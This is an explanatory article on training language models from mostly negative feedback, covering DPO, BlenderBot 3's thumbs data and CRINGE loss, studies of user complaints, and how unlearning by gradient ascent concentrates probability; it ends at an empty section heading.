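# Aligning language models when almost all feedback is negative

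## What one-sided feedback is and how models are trained on it

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Later stages, called post-training, turn the model into an assistant. Much of post-training uses feedback. People or automatic tests judge the model's outputs, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more outputs like those that passed and fewer like those that failed.

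In the textbook form of feedback, a paid labeller compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Ordinary use seldom produces such comparisons. Instead, a user clicks a thumbs-down, types "no, that's wrong", reports an answer as harmful, or runs the model's code and sees it fail. Each of these marks one output as bad without showing what a good one would have looked like. Feedback is one-sided when nearly all of it is like this.

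Binary feedback is a label of good or bad on a single output, with no comparison to another output. Flag-only feedback comes through a channel where people can report bad outputs but cannot mark good ones. In negative-only training, the only signal from people or tests is that certain outputs are bad. A thumbs-up/thumbs-down widget collects binary feedback that is not flag-only, but a developer can still use that feedback for negative-only training by discarding the thumbs-up clicks.

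### Probabilities and fine-tuning

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the model gives that answer 9% of the time. The product of hundreds of such numbers is tiny, so practitioners work with logarithms. The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one, so lowering the probability of one output raises the probability of others.

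Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, shifting these probabilities by changing the model's weights. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a pretrained model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue with more questions about capitals. After fine-tuning on instructions and responses, it answers that the capital is Paris. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. Outputs sampled from the current policy are called on-policy data, while those from another model or an older version are off-policy.

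### Rewards and the pull of the reference model

In reinforcement learning, the policy (the model being trained) generates an output, receives a numerical score called the reward, and is updated to make high-scoring outputs more likely. People cannot score millions of outputs by hand, so developers often first train a reward model to predict the feedback an output would receive. Most reward models learn from pairs of outputs in which one is preferred to the other. Lambert also describes a type that learns from a right-or-wrong label on each output, which suits binary feedback because the examples don't have to be paired. This type still needs examples of both right and wrong outputs. If all the examples are wrong, the reward model can minimise its training loss by predicting failure for every output, which makes its scores useless.

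Policy-gradient methods turn the reward into a change of weights. For a prompt x and output y, the update has the form

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where θ stands for the weights and π for the policy. The gradient term is the direction in which the weights must move to make y more likely, and Ψ is a number for how good y was. A positive Ψ raises the output's probability and a negative Ψ lowers it.

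How much a failure affects training depends on the choice of Ψ. With a raw reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, failures cause no update. Most methods subtract a baseline, such as the average reward over several attempts at the same prompt. If one attempt in eight passes, the average is 0.125, so the pass gets a weight of +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. Training then makes the successful answer much more likely and each failed answer slightly less likely. Negative-only training only makes failed answers less likely, and nothing in the formula directs the freed probability towards better answers.

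The usual safeguard is a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this round of training. For any output, the log-ratio is the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. An answer that falls from 10% to 2% has a log-ratio of about −1.6. The average log-ratio over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved. Developers subtract it from the reward as a KL penalty:

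$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only near the kind of output it was trained on, and a policy without the penalty can narrow to a single high-scoring answer.

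The KL penalty suits negative feedback because it is small when training removes a bad output and large when training abandons good ones. Suppose a bad answer has probability 10%, and training removes it and scales up everything else in proportion. The KL divergence is then only about 0.1. If training instead replaces all outputs with one stock reply that used to have probability 1%, the divergence is 4.6. A KL penalty is one example of an anchor, which is anything that specifies what training should keep while it makes bad outputs less likely. The model's own earlier answers can also serve as an anchor. Without one, training against bad outputs can end in collapse, a broad loss of ability or variety that shows up as gibberish, repetition or one stock answer. Experiments on unlearning show the mechanism most clearly. Developers do sometimes drop the penalty, and according to Lambert, many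 did so for long training runs on reasoning problems, where the reward was less open to exploitation.

### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the sampling of new outputs during training. Their method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains on pairs. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

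$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. Here h(y) is the log-ratio of an answer y, policy against reference model, and β plays the same part as in the KL penalty. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start the policy equals the reference model, both log-ratios are zero, and the loss is 0.69. Take β = 0.1. If the preferred answer's log-ratio rises to +1 and the rejected one's falls to −2, the loss drops to 0.55.

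The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the good and bad answers, so log-ratios of −1 and −4 give the same loss as any other pair with a gap of 3. DPO can therefore reduce its loss while making both answers less likely. It limits its updates by giving less weight to pairs that the policy already orders correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

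A thumbs-down supplies a rejected response, y_l, but no preferred response, y_w, to pair it with. Still, *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that binary labels are more abundant than pairs, and cheaper and faster to collect. Researchers therefore have good reason either to design losses that accept single labels or to find the missing better answer elsewhere.

### Four sources of one-sided feedback

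The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) sorts feedback by origin into explicit human judgments, implicit signals in user behaviour, judgments by other models, and checks by an environment such as a test suite. The one-sided feedback in the cases below comes mainly from four sources, which do not correspond one-to-one with these categories.

Rating buttons are the most familiar source of feedback, and Lambert counts them among the most common ways to gather it on deployed models. Users can give both praise and complaints, and the rates of each have been measured for Meta's public chatbot BlenderBot 3. Any imbalance therefore comes from the model's outputs or from the people who click. Clicking takes almost no effort, but it doesn't explain why the user gave that rating.

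Complaints in follow-up messages include a reason. Someone who writes "I asked for a summary, not a list" has identified the fault and partly described the fix. But such messages are hard to find among millions of ordinary ones. The automatic detector developed in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) was 81% accurate on one test set but only 42% accurate on a second, where it missed feedback in 43% of cases. A developer who trains on detected complaints therefore trains partly on the detector's errors.

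Harm reports come from users who flag an output as dangerous or abusive, and from testers whose job is to provoke such outputs. These reports are the clearest flag-only channel, since hardly anyone files a report that an answer was harmless. They also cluster around whatever the reporters happened to look for.

The last source is automatic tests, in which a program checks whether code runs or a sum is correct. The survey describes such signals as typically low in noise but limited to tasks with checkable answers. They become one-sided when the task is too hard for the model and most attempts fail. Total failure can also be caused by a fault in the extractor, the code that picks the final answer out of the model's text. Verma's (2026) troubleshooting guide in *What Broke & Why* lists the extractor among the first things to check when the reward stays at zero.

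### Three things that skew can mean

A log with 95% negative labels may describe three quite different situations.

In one, most outputs really are bad. The labels are accurate and the model is weak at the task. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, work out the consequence for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used policy-gradient method that samples a group of attempts at each question and scores each attempt against the group's average. If every attempt fails, every attempt equals the average, and the question produces no update. With a success rate p and G attempts, the chance of a group with both passes and failures is

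$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

The chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is 99% at a success rate of one half, 34% at 5%, and under 1% at one in a thousand. When every attempt fails, giving failures more weight does not help, because the training signal being multiplied is zero. Developers need more good outputs, which they can get by sampling more attempts or selecting easier problems. Lambert reports that many teams keep only problems the starting model solves 20 to 80% of the time. Xia and colleagues add hints to the question, and favour hints that lead to a correct solution that would still be plausible without the hint. Advice to try factoring an expression may teach the model something lasting, whereas giving it the factors mostly helps with that one question.

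In another situation, the outputs are mostly fine, but most of the people who respond are unhappy. This is selection bias, meaning that outputs that receive feedback differ systematically from those that do not. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system where the raw feedback implied that 34% of answers were satisfactory and the corrected estimate was 83%. The 83% is a model's estimate from an earlier publication of the same method, but the gap is plausible, since it would arise if dissatisfied users were about nine times as likely to respond as satisfied ones.

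The remedy here is reweighting, which in training means multiplying the loss on rare or under-reported examples so that they count for more. Morandi and Viswanathan apply the same idea to measurement. They group conversations by topic, estimate quality within each topic, and average the results by each topic's share of all traffic instead of its share of the feedback. Topic shares alone were not enough, because a few good answers can produce the same logs as many good answers if the users who receive the few are more likely to rate them. The correction therefore also needs outside knowledge of how readily each group responds. In simulations on a public dataset, with GPT-4's scores as a proxy for the truth, estimates that used rough knowledge of response rates came within 4 to 13 percentage points of the true figure, while those without it were off by 22 to 33.

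In the remaining case, the channel accepts only complaints, so there are no positive labels to reweight, and the absence of a complaint is a poor substitute. Suppose one answer in ten is bad, and users flag one in fifty of the bad answers and none of the good ones. An unflagged answer then has a 9.8% chance of being bad, compared with 10% for all answers. Information about good outputs must come from outside the channel, such as from the reference model, a second model that rewrites the flagged answer, or people who rate a random sample.

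### How much a single label tells

Negative feedback is less informative than positive feedback when good answers are rare. Suppose a question has 1,000 possible answers, exactly one is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. Identifying it takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A "good" label on an answer identifies it immediately and so provides all 10 bits. A first "bad" label leaves 999 candidates and provides only log₂(1,000/999), or about 0.0014 bits. A model that tried the answers one after another would need around 500 attempts on average to find the good one.

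In the reverse case, one of 1,000 answers is bad and the other 999 are good. A "good" label rules out only one candidate and gives 0.0014 bits of information about which answer is bad, while a "bad" label identifies the bad answer and gives about 10 bits. No one has to tell the model what to write instead, because every other answer is good.

A label with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so the rarer label carries more information. That label is an honest complaint for a polished assistant that rarely errs, and a pass for a model that fails nearly every programming task. Averaged over both outcomes, a binary label carries at most one bit, a limit that *STRIDE* (2026) uses to argue for feedback in words. In the 1,000-answer example, the average is only 0.011 bits. Training on rare successes is also noisy. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves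 that, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the signal-to-noise ratio of a single sample's update is at most the square root of the pass rate, or about 0.03 when one attempt in 1,000 succeeds.

Unlike the answers in the example, real outputs are related to one another. A model that learns to avoid one insult will probably avoid similar ones, so a "bad" label can affect many outputs besides the one it marks. It can also make good outputs less likely if they resemble the bad one.

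The cases below raise four questions. Why can lowering the probability of bad outputs ruin an otherwise sound model? How much of the damage can reweighting repair? When people or tests only identify bad outputs, where does information about good outputs come from? And how does training on one-sided feedback change the values a model learns?

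## BlenderBot 3: what users of a public chatbot marked as good and bad

In August 2022 Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a chatbot for general conversation, to adults in the United States. The bot could search the internet and store facts about the user in a long-term memory. Meta planned from the start to train later versions on the conversations and to release the data, so outsiders can study users' feedback in a way they can't with most commercial chatbots.

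*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a public chatbot with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down icon on every bot message. Clicking thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, or other. The bot then apologised in its next message and sometimes asked what it could have done better. The site therefore collected binary feedback, with extra detail only for dislikes.

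### How often users clicked

Before the wider release, Meta recruited some early users with a small advertising campaign and tested two sizes of the model, one with 3 billion parameters (the network's adjustable weights) and one with 175 billion. Users liked 3.41% of the smaller model's 15,088 messages and disliked about 3.2%, for all reasons combined. For the larger model, with 9,197 messages, the figures were 4.0% and 3.0%. Shuster and colleagues collected the two sets at different times and warn against using them to compare the models. In both sets, likes slightly outnumbered dislikes, and about 93% of messages received neither.

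*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) found nearly the same balance in a far larger sample of 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. These included about 2.8 million messages from the bot. About 31% of users gave feedback, and 19% of conversations contained at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

| Bot messages | Liked | Disliked |
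|---|---|---|
| 3B model, first users | 3.41% | 3.16% |
| 175B model, first users | 4.0% | 2.99% |
| August to November 2022, all conversations | 2.26% | 2.20% |
| of these, standard conversations | 2.58% | 2.43% |
| of these, adversarial conversations | 1.48% | 1.63% |

When praise and complaint each took one click, BlenderBot 3 users gave about as much praise as complaint, so feedback on a deployed chatbot is not always heavily skewed towards complaints. In the larger sample, 86% of dislikes were for nonsensical or off-topic replies, and under 5% were for inappropriate ones.

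The table's last two rows roughly divide conversations into adversarial and standard. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if the site's safety classifier, a model that detects unsafe text, flagged more than 5% of its messages. About a quarter of conversations met that test. Crowdworkers, who are paid online annotators, rated 45.5% of the human messages in adversarial conversations as good, compared with 75.4% in standard ones. They rated 77.2% of the bot's messages in adversarial conversations as good, compared with 85.5% in standard ones, and inappropriate bot messages were four times as common. Yet users in adversarial conversations clicked thumbs-down less often. A developer who counted only dislikes per message would have concluded, contrary to the crowdworkers' ratings, that the bot behaved better with hostile users.

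### How clean the labels were

Shuster and colleagues asked three crowdworkers to judge messages from the 3B model that users had already rated. The crowdworkers agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes. The counting rule favoured dislikes, because one negative vote out of three was enough to make a message a dislike, so the higher figure may not mean that dislikes are more reliable. If each crowdworker independently had a 10% chance of objecting to a good message, 27% of good messages would be counted as dislikes.

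Xu and colleagues used a majority vote instead and got the opposite result. Crowdworkers rated 89.7% of liked messages as good. They also rated as good 38.4% of the messages that users disliked as "off topic", 45.8% of those disliked as "inappropriate", 53.2% of those disliked as "nonsensical" and 70.5% of those disliked for "other" reasons. Weighted by how often users chose each reason, these shares average almost 50%.

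A dislike was still more informative than a like. Crowdworkers rated 82.5% of the messages that had neither as good, so a like raised the chance that a message was good by only 7 points. A dislike lowered it by more than 30. Most of the bot's messages were good, so this fits the rule that the rarer verdict is more informative.

Crowdworkers judged 83% of the bot's messages good, but only about half of users' ratings were likes. Part of the gap comes from selection bias, because users rated worse messages than average. Crowdworkers judged about 70% of the rated messages good. The rest of the gap, somewhat more than half, comes from dislikes that crowdworkers did not share. Some of those dislikes were careless or malicious, but others may have been correct, since users know what they wanted from the bot and crowdworkers have to guess.

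Malicious users are easier to detect when their labels are considered together rather than one at a time. Shuster and colleagues report a test in which half of the users supplying safety labels were trolls. Ordinary training produced an error rate of 31%. Filtering suspicious examples individually reduced it to 19% at best, and also considering each user's other labels reduced it to 12%. The benefit was smaller on real thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on this feedback and tested it on messages where three crowdworkers agreed. The model was right 80.7% of the time, and 82.0% after they removed users whose labels often conflicted with its predictions.

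Crowdworker labels were far more useful per label than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a separate comparison on validation data, a reward model trained on 1,931 crowdworker labels reached 82.5%, against 80.7% for one trained on roughly 79,000 thumbs ratings. The comparison somewhat favors the crowdworker labels, because crowdworkers also supplied the correct answers used for scoring. Combining the cleaned thumbs ratings with the full set of crowdworker labels gave 89.2% on the test data, barely above the 88.8% from crowdworker labels alone.

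### The CRINGE loss

To train the successor, Xu and colleagues needed a method that could use bad replies as well as good ones. They chose the CRINGE loss, short for "ContRastive Iterative Negative GEneration", which Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, had developed at Meta. Good replies receive ordinary training, which makes each of their tokens more likely. For a bad reply, the method goes through the text token by token:

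1. The model computes a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. Higher logits mean higher probabilities.
2. The method takes the k tokens with the highest logits, leaving out the token that actually appears in the bad reply.
3. It samples one of these k tokens at random, favouring those with higher logits.
4. It lowers the logit of the bad reply's token and raises that of the sampled token.

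With s⁻ for the logit of the penalised token and s⁺ for that of the sampled one, the loss at each position is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Cr}} = \log\big(1 + e^{\,s^- - s^+}\big)$$

If the penalised token has a logit of 3 and the sampled token a logit of 2, the loss is 1.31. After training moves these logits to 1 and 4, the loss is 0.05, and the force pushing them apart has shrunk from 0.73 to 0.05. The method almost stops pushing once the unwanted token ranks well below a plausible alternative, so it doesn't drive the unwanted token's probability towards zero without limit.

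The total loss adds the two parts, with a weight α that sets how much the bad examples count:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Cr}}$$

Here the first term is the ordinary loss on good replies. An older method, unlikelihood training, lowers the bad token's probability relative to the whole vocabulary. CRINGE instead shifts that probability towards a token that already had a high probability under the model. This works only if the model's own predictions are decent. If the most likely substitutes for an insult are other insults, the loss makes one of them more likely. The method also penalises every token of a bad reply, including harmless words that a good reply would need.

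Adolphs and colleagues then repeat the process. They train a classifier on the original labels, use it to label new replies from the improved model, and train again on the enlarged dataset. The new data is closer to on-policy because the replies come from a recent version of the model.

The method was tested on three tasks. In one, the model had to reply safely to toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions. In another, it had to avoid contradicting its earlier statements in a conversation. The third used about 22,000 conversations in which people had marked each reply as good or bad. Results on this task were measured with F1, which scores the word overlap between the model's reply and a good human reply from 0 to 100.

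| Method | Safe replies | Replies without contradiction | Dialogue F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | 59.4% | 79.3% | 14.9 |
| Unlikelihood training | 86.7% | 92.3% | 17.5 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 95.3% | 17.8 |
| CRINGE, repeated | 99.9% | 96.5% | 17.8 |

The models did not become safer by giving bland replies, since F1 on ordinary conversation rose slightly in the safety experiment, from 15.9 to 16.6. The 99.9% figure calls for some caution because the classifier that scored the replies had also labelled the training data for the second round. Adolphs and colleagues checked the result with a separate toxicity detector, and CRINGE again did better than the other methods. In the dialogue task, the second round did not help overall, and F1 fell from 18.4 to 17.8 on topics absent from the training data.

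Every model in these experiments learned from good replies as well as bad ones, so none of the experiments is a case of negative-only training. Adolphs and colleagues also assumed that labels were honest, but the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on BlenderBot 3 were not all honest.

### Training the successor

Xu and colleagues first compared several ways of using the data with the 3B model. They used their best reward model to estimate the share of good replies, and they calculated F1 against replies written by members of their laboratory. The starting model had an estimated 83.3% good replies and an F1 of 16.5.

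Applying CRINGE directly to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings raised the estimated share of good replies to 85.1% but lowered F1 to 15.2. Training a reward model on the same ratings and using it to label all of the bot's messages gave scores of 89.5% and 16.8. The reward model supplied labels for the messages that nobody had rated, which were the vast majority, and corrected some of the users' errors. A reward model that had also been trained on crowdworker and safety data scored 90.4% and 17.5, and a second round of training raised these scores to 94.5% and 17.8.

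Training only on the replies that the best reward model labelled good gave a score of 90.3% from that reward model and an F1 of 16.6. Adding the replies labelled bad barely changed the percentage but raised F1 by 0.8. Measured by the percentage, nearly all of the improvement over the starting model came from the good replies, but measured by F1, most of it came from the bad ones. F1 is the better evidence here because the reward model that produced the percentages also labelled the training data.

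To make the bot safer, Xu and colleagues added its unsafe messages as negative examples for CRINGE, without pairing them with good replies. The estimated share of good replies then fell from 90.4% to 71.3%, and F1 fell from 17.5 to 12.3. In the most hostile conversations, the share of safe replies rose only from 59.8% to 64.8%, about the same as the original model's. The model often produced incoherent text. Xu and colleagues suspect that it had too few examples of what to say about sensitive subjects, since the loss "only tells it *what not to say*". The training data still contained many good replies to other messages, but they did not prevent the drop in quality.

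Xu and colleagues fixed the problem by supplying the missing good answers, which took a few attempts. They first replaced each unsafe message with a stock reply that proposed a change of subject. This made the model almost perfectly safe, but the model gave the stock reply everywhere, and its estimated share of good replies dropped to 39.7%. Varying the wording and naming the topic raised that share back to 87.7%. They then added the same stock replies as negative examples in harmless conversations, which taught the model when not to change the subject. After this, 99.6% of its replies in the most hostile conversations were safe, with no loss in the estimated share of good replies. Even the original negative examples then did no harm, and safety rose slightly, to 99.8%.

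The team built the full-size successor, BlenderBot 3x, by running three rounds of CRINGE on the 175B model. They discarded supposedly good examples from users who had written unsafe messages, and in later rounds kept only labels to which the reward model gave a probability above 80%. In a test on 213 conversations with harmless contexts, crowdworkers rated 85.3% of the old model's replies as good. This rose to 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% over the three rounds.

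Users of the public site also liked more of the new model's messages (3.47%, up from 2.12% for the old one) and disliked fewer (1.40%, down from 1.63%). Likes rose from 57% to 71% of all clicks. However, the sample was only 957 conversations, and users marked slightly more of the new model's messages as nonsensical, whereas crowdworkers had marked fewer. The experiment supports using thumbs as data for a reward model, with crowdworker labels to correct them, but gives little support for training on the thumbs directly.

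### Feedback in follow-up messages

BlenderBot's users pressed the good and bad buttons almost equally often, but in another study the feedback users wrote in their messages was mostly negative. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, searched LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. They read 300 conversations by hand and removed the offensive and non-English ones. In the remaining 223, they found 101 pieces of feedback, only 9 of them positive.

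Of the other 92 messages, 37 repeated or rephrased the request, 24 asked for something that the answer should have included, and only 31 told the model outright that it was wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues place requests for clarification somewhere between praise and criticism. If only the 31 messages that told the model it was wrong count as negative, negative feedback outnumbered positive by about 3 to 1 instead of 10 to 1.

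The team then had a language model search the whole collection. It extracted 173,859 pieces of feedback, about 15 negative for each positive. On the hand-labelled conversations, only 43% of the feedback it extracted matched the human annotation, and it found 58% of the feedback the annotator had found. The model detected feedback about as often in WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's GPT models, finding some in 485 of the first 1,000 conversations with more than one exchange.

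Praise is also scarce in other collections. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) puts positive feedback at 1.25% of user messages and explains that satisfied users often just end the conversation. Don-Yehiya and colleagues add that users may get a better answer by correcting the model but gain nothing by thanking it. Feedback buttons remove much of this difference, since clicking either one does little to improve the current answer.

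*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) compares feedback from thumb clicks and written messages in one product, the coding assistant Cider Chat. Developers clicked a thumb on about 0.6% of turns. An automatic analysis of their messages found negative sentiment in about 7% of turns and positive sentiment in about 1%. The messages thus yielded over ten times as many signals as the thumbs, but with about seven negative signals for every positive one.

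It is less clear whether such feedback improves a model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained models on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. A human annotator, who did not know which model had written which answer, preferred the new versions to the originals in 69 to 82% of comparisons. Much of that gain came from training on any chat data. For the largest model, GPT-4 as judge preferred the version trained on praised answers to the original 78% of the time, and a version trained on randomly chosen answers 75% of the time. The team then added negative feedback with KTO, the loss for unpaired good and bad outputs, using only the messages that told the model it was wrong and discarding many of those to offset the skew. This raised the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the trained model by one point, to 79%.

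*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* gives a more sceptical account, based on labels for every user turn after the opening request in about 109 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Positive feedback was again rare, and some of it came from users thanking models for complying with requests that the models should have refused. Training towards praised answers would reinforce that behaviour. Refusals made up less than 3% of the answers in every group, so they did not explain the complaints.

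The same researchers used KTO to train two models on good and bad labels from this feedback, and had GPT-4 grade the results on two benchmarks. MT-Bench consists of 80 short, hand-written tasks, and WildBench of longer requests from real users. Vicuna-7B was already trained for chat. Its MT-Bench score barely changed, but its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with feedback from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and to 24.3 with feedback from WildChat. Mistral-7B, which started far lower, improved in all four comparisons, though one gain was only 0.2 points.

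The researchers also tested whether the content of the complaints could improve training. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, rewrote the answers that users had complained about, using either the request and the complaint or the request alone, and the researchers trained the two smaller models on the results. Including the complaint raised MT-Bench scores in three of four settings but lowered WildBench scores in all four, in the worst case from 51.7 to 31.8 for Mistral-7B. Training on answers to randomly chosen requests produced WildBench scores at least as high as training on answers to the requests that had drawn complaints, which suggests that the stronger model's writing mattered more than the feedback. One possible explanation, according to the researchers, is that users often complain about wishes they left out of the original request. A model that learns to guess at such wishes may follow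 detailed instructions less closely, and WildBench has many of these.

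## Unlearning: how pushing probabilities down damages a model

BlenderBot's developers found that their model became incoherent after they added unsafe messages as negative examples. The cause is easier to isolate in machine unlearning, where a developer trains a finished model to stop producing particular text, such as a private address, a copyrighted novel or advice on building a weapon. The simplest methods train only on the text to be removed, called the forget set, which makes unlearning the clearest case of negative-only training.

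Ideally, unlearning would produce the model that the developer would have had by training from scratch without the forget set. Retraining a large model for every deletion request is too expensive, so researchers look for cheaper updates and use a retrained model only for comparison in experiments.

### Two losses for unwanted text

Unlikelihood training began as a cure for repetition. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, trained a 16-layer language model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages by always choosing the most likely next word. In these continuations 44% of four-word sequences were duplicates, against 0.6% in human text. For a token c that the model should avoid, with probability p(c), they added the loss

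$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{UL}} = -\log\big(1 - p(c)\big)$$

This loss is zero when the token has no probability and grows as the token becomes more likely. Welleck and colleagues first applied it to words that had already appeared in the passage, then to repeated sequences in the model's own continuations. Duplicates fell to 5.8%, but the model became slightly worse at predicting real text, with perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rising from 25.6 to 26.7. The researchers always combined the penalty with ordinary training on human text, which kept the model from drifting too far.

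Gradient ascent is the cruder method. Ordinary training minimises −log p for each example, and gradient ascent reverses the sign:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}} = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This loss is the natural logarithm of the output's probability, which has no lower bound, so there is no minimum at which training could settle. The loss drops by 4.6 when the probability falls from 100% to 1%, by another 4.6 when it falls from 1% to 0.01%, and by the same amount with every further hundredfold reduction, even though by then the model almost never writes the text.

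### What one downward step does to the alternatives

At each position the model computes a logit z for every token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Let y be the penalised token. The derivative of log p_y is 1 − p_y with respect to its own logit and −p_i with respect to any other logit. Gradient ascent on the loss moves the logits against these derivatives. With step size η, and treating the logits as free to move independently, the update is

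$$z_y \leftarrow z_y - \eta\,(1 - p_y), \qquad z_i \leftarrow z_i + \eta\, p_i \quad (i \neq y)$$

The penalised option's logit falls by 1 − p, and every other logit rises in proportion to its own probability. Options that were already likely get the largest boost. Take four options, A to D, and a step size of 1:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| One step against D | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
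| Five steps against D | 0.99 | 0.006 | 0.002 | under 0.0001 |
| One step against A | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Five steps against A | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.005 |

Penalising D, which the model hardly ever chose, concentrates probability on A, the most likely option. A gains 0.10, but D's probability was only 0.01, so more than nine tenths of the gain comes from B and C, which were not penalised. If B was the best answer, penalising D has made the model less likely to choose B. Penalising A has the opposite effect at first, moving 0.10 from A to the other three options.

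D resembles an off-policy negative, such as a bad answer by another model or an example invented by a tester. A resembles an on-policy negative, because a model's own samples are mostly outputs to which it assigns high probability. But on-policy data becomes off-policy as the model trains. After five steps against A, the model rarely produces A, and B is now the most likely output at 90%. A developer who trains for many passes over an old log of complaints is soon penalising outputs that the model has stopped producing. Drawing fresh samples from the current model avoids this problem.

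Penalties on fresh, on-policy samples carry information only when some outputs receive a smaller penalty or none. Suppose the model samples an option from its own probabilities and receives the same penalty whatever it draws. A's logit falls by 0.30 in the 70% of draws that produce A and rises by 0.70 in the other 30%, so its average change is zero. The same holds for B, C and D.

On the same four options, unlikelihood training lowers the penalised logit by p instead of 1 − p. A step against D moves D's logit by only 0.01 and changes almost nothing, while a step against A leaves A at 0.44. The penalised logit therefore moves most for mistakes the model makes often, and moves less as they disappear. But the other logits rise by their own probabilities multiplied by p/(1 − p), a factor that grows without limit as p approaches one. *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing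 Bad Examples* (Tuan and Wang, 2024) traces broken language after unlikelihood training partly to very large downward updates on words that good and bad answers share.

### Concentration in fine-tuned models

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call the concentration of probability on the most likely option the squeezing effect. They prove that, for a simple classifier with a softmax output, a step that penalises one option always lowers its probability and always raises the probability of the most likely other option. The effect tends to be stronger when the model's probabilities are already concentrated on a few options, as they usually are after pretraining, and when the penalised option was unlikely to begin with. If all options start out equally likely, the probability removed from the penalised option spreads evenly over the others.

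Ren and Sutherland then looked for the effect in language models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each model with DPO on 5,000 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, all written in advance. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probabilities of both answers and many other texts, including paraphrases of the two answers, answers to unrelated questions and scrambled sentences. All of these eventually became less likely, even the preferred answers.

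The missing probability had gone to the model's top-ranked tokens. Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of the model's top-ranked next token at each position in the preferred answer. The total over an answer rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes over the data. Ordinary fine-tuning on preferred answers had raised the log-probability of those answers by less, from −130 to −90. A top-ranked token is not necessarily part of a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability explains why models sometimes start repeating phrases after preference training.

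Every DPO pair includes a preferred answer, which ought to help. Tuan and Wang explain when it does. At the first token where the two answers differ, the model has seen the same text for both, so the side effects of the two updates on all other tokens cancel. In the four-option example, a pair that prefers C to D raises C's logit by 1 and lowers D's by 1. The probabilities become about (0.61, 0.17, 0.21, 0.003). The favourite's probability falls and C's more than doubles, whereas a thumbs-down on D alone would have cut C's by a third.

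The cancellation becomes less reliable later in the answers, where the preceding words differ. Ren and Sutherland accept that the two pushes cancel in identical contexts but argue that squeezing still dominates in dissimilar ones. DPO gives less weight to well-separated pairs, which should limit the damage, but *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, finds that this reduction is often too weak for "easy negatives", bad answers to which the model already assigns low probability.

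Ren and Sutherland's counterintuitive remedy was to fine-tune the model on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones before DPO, so that the rejected answers were no longer improbable when DPO began pushing them down. The resulting model was slightly worse at first, winning 47% of comparisons against the usual procedure with ChatGPT as judge. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude. By the sixth pass, these figures had fallen to 67% and 54%. The result supports the softmax account, since making the rejected answers closer to on-policy reduced the damage.

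### Negative Preference Optimization

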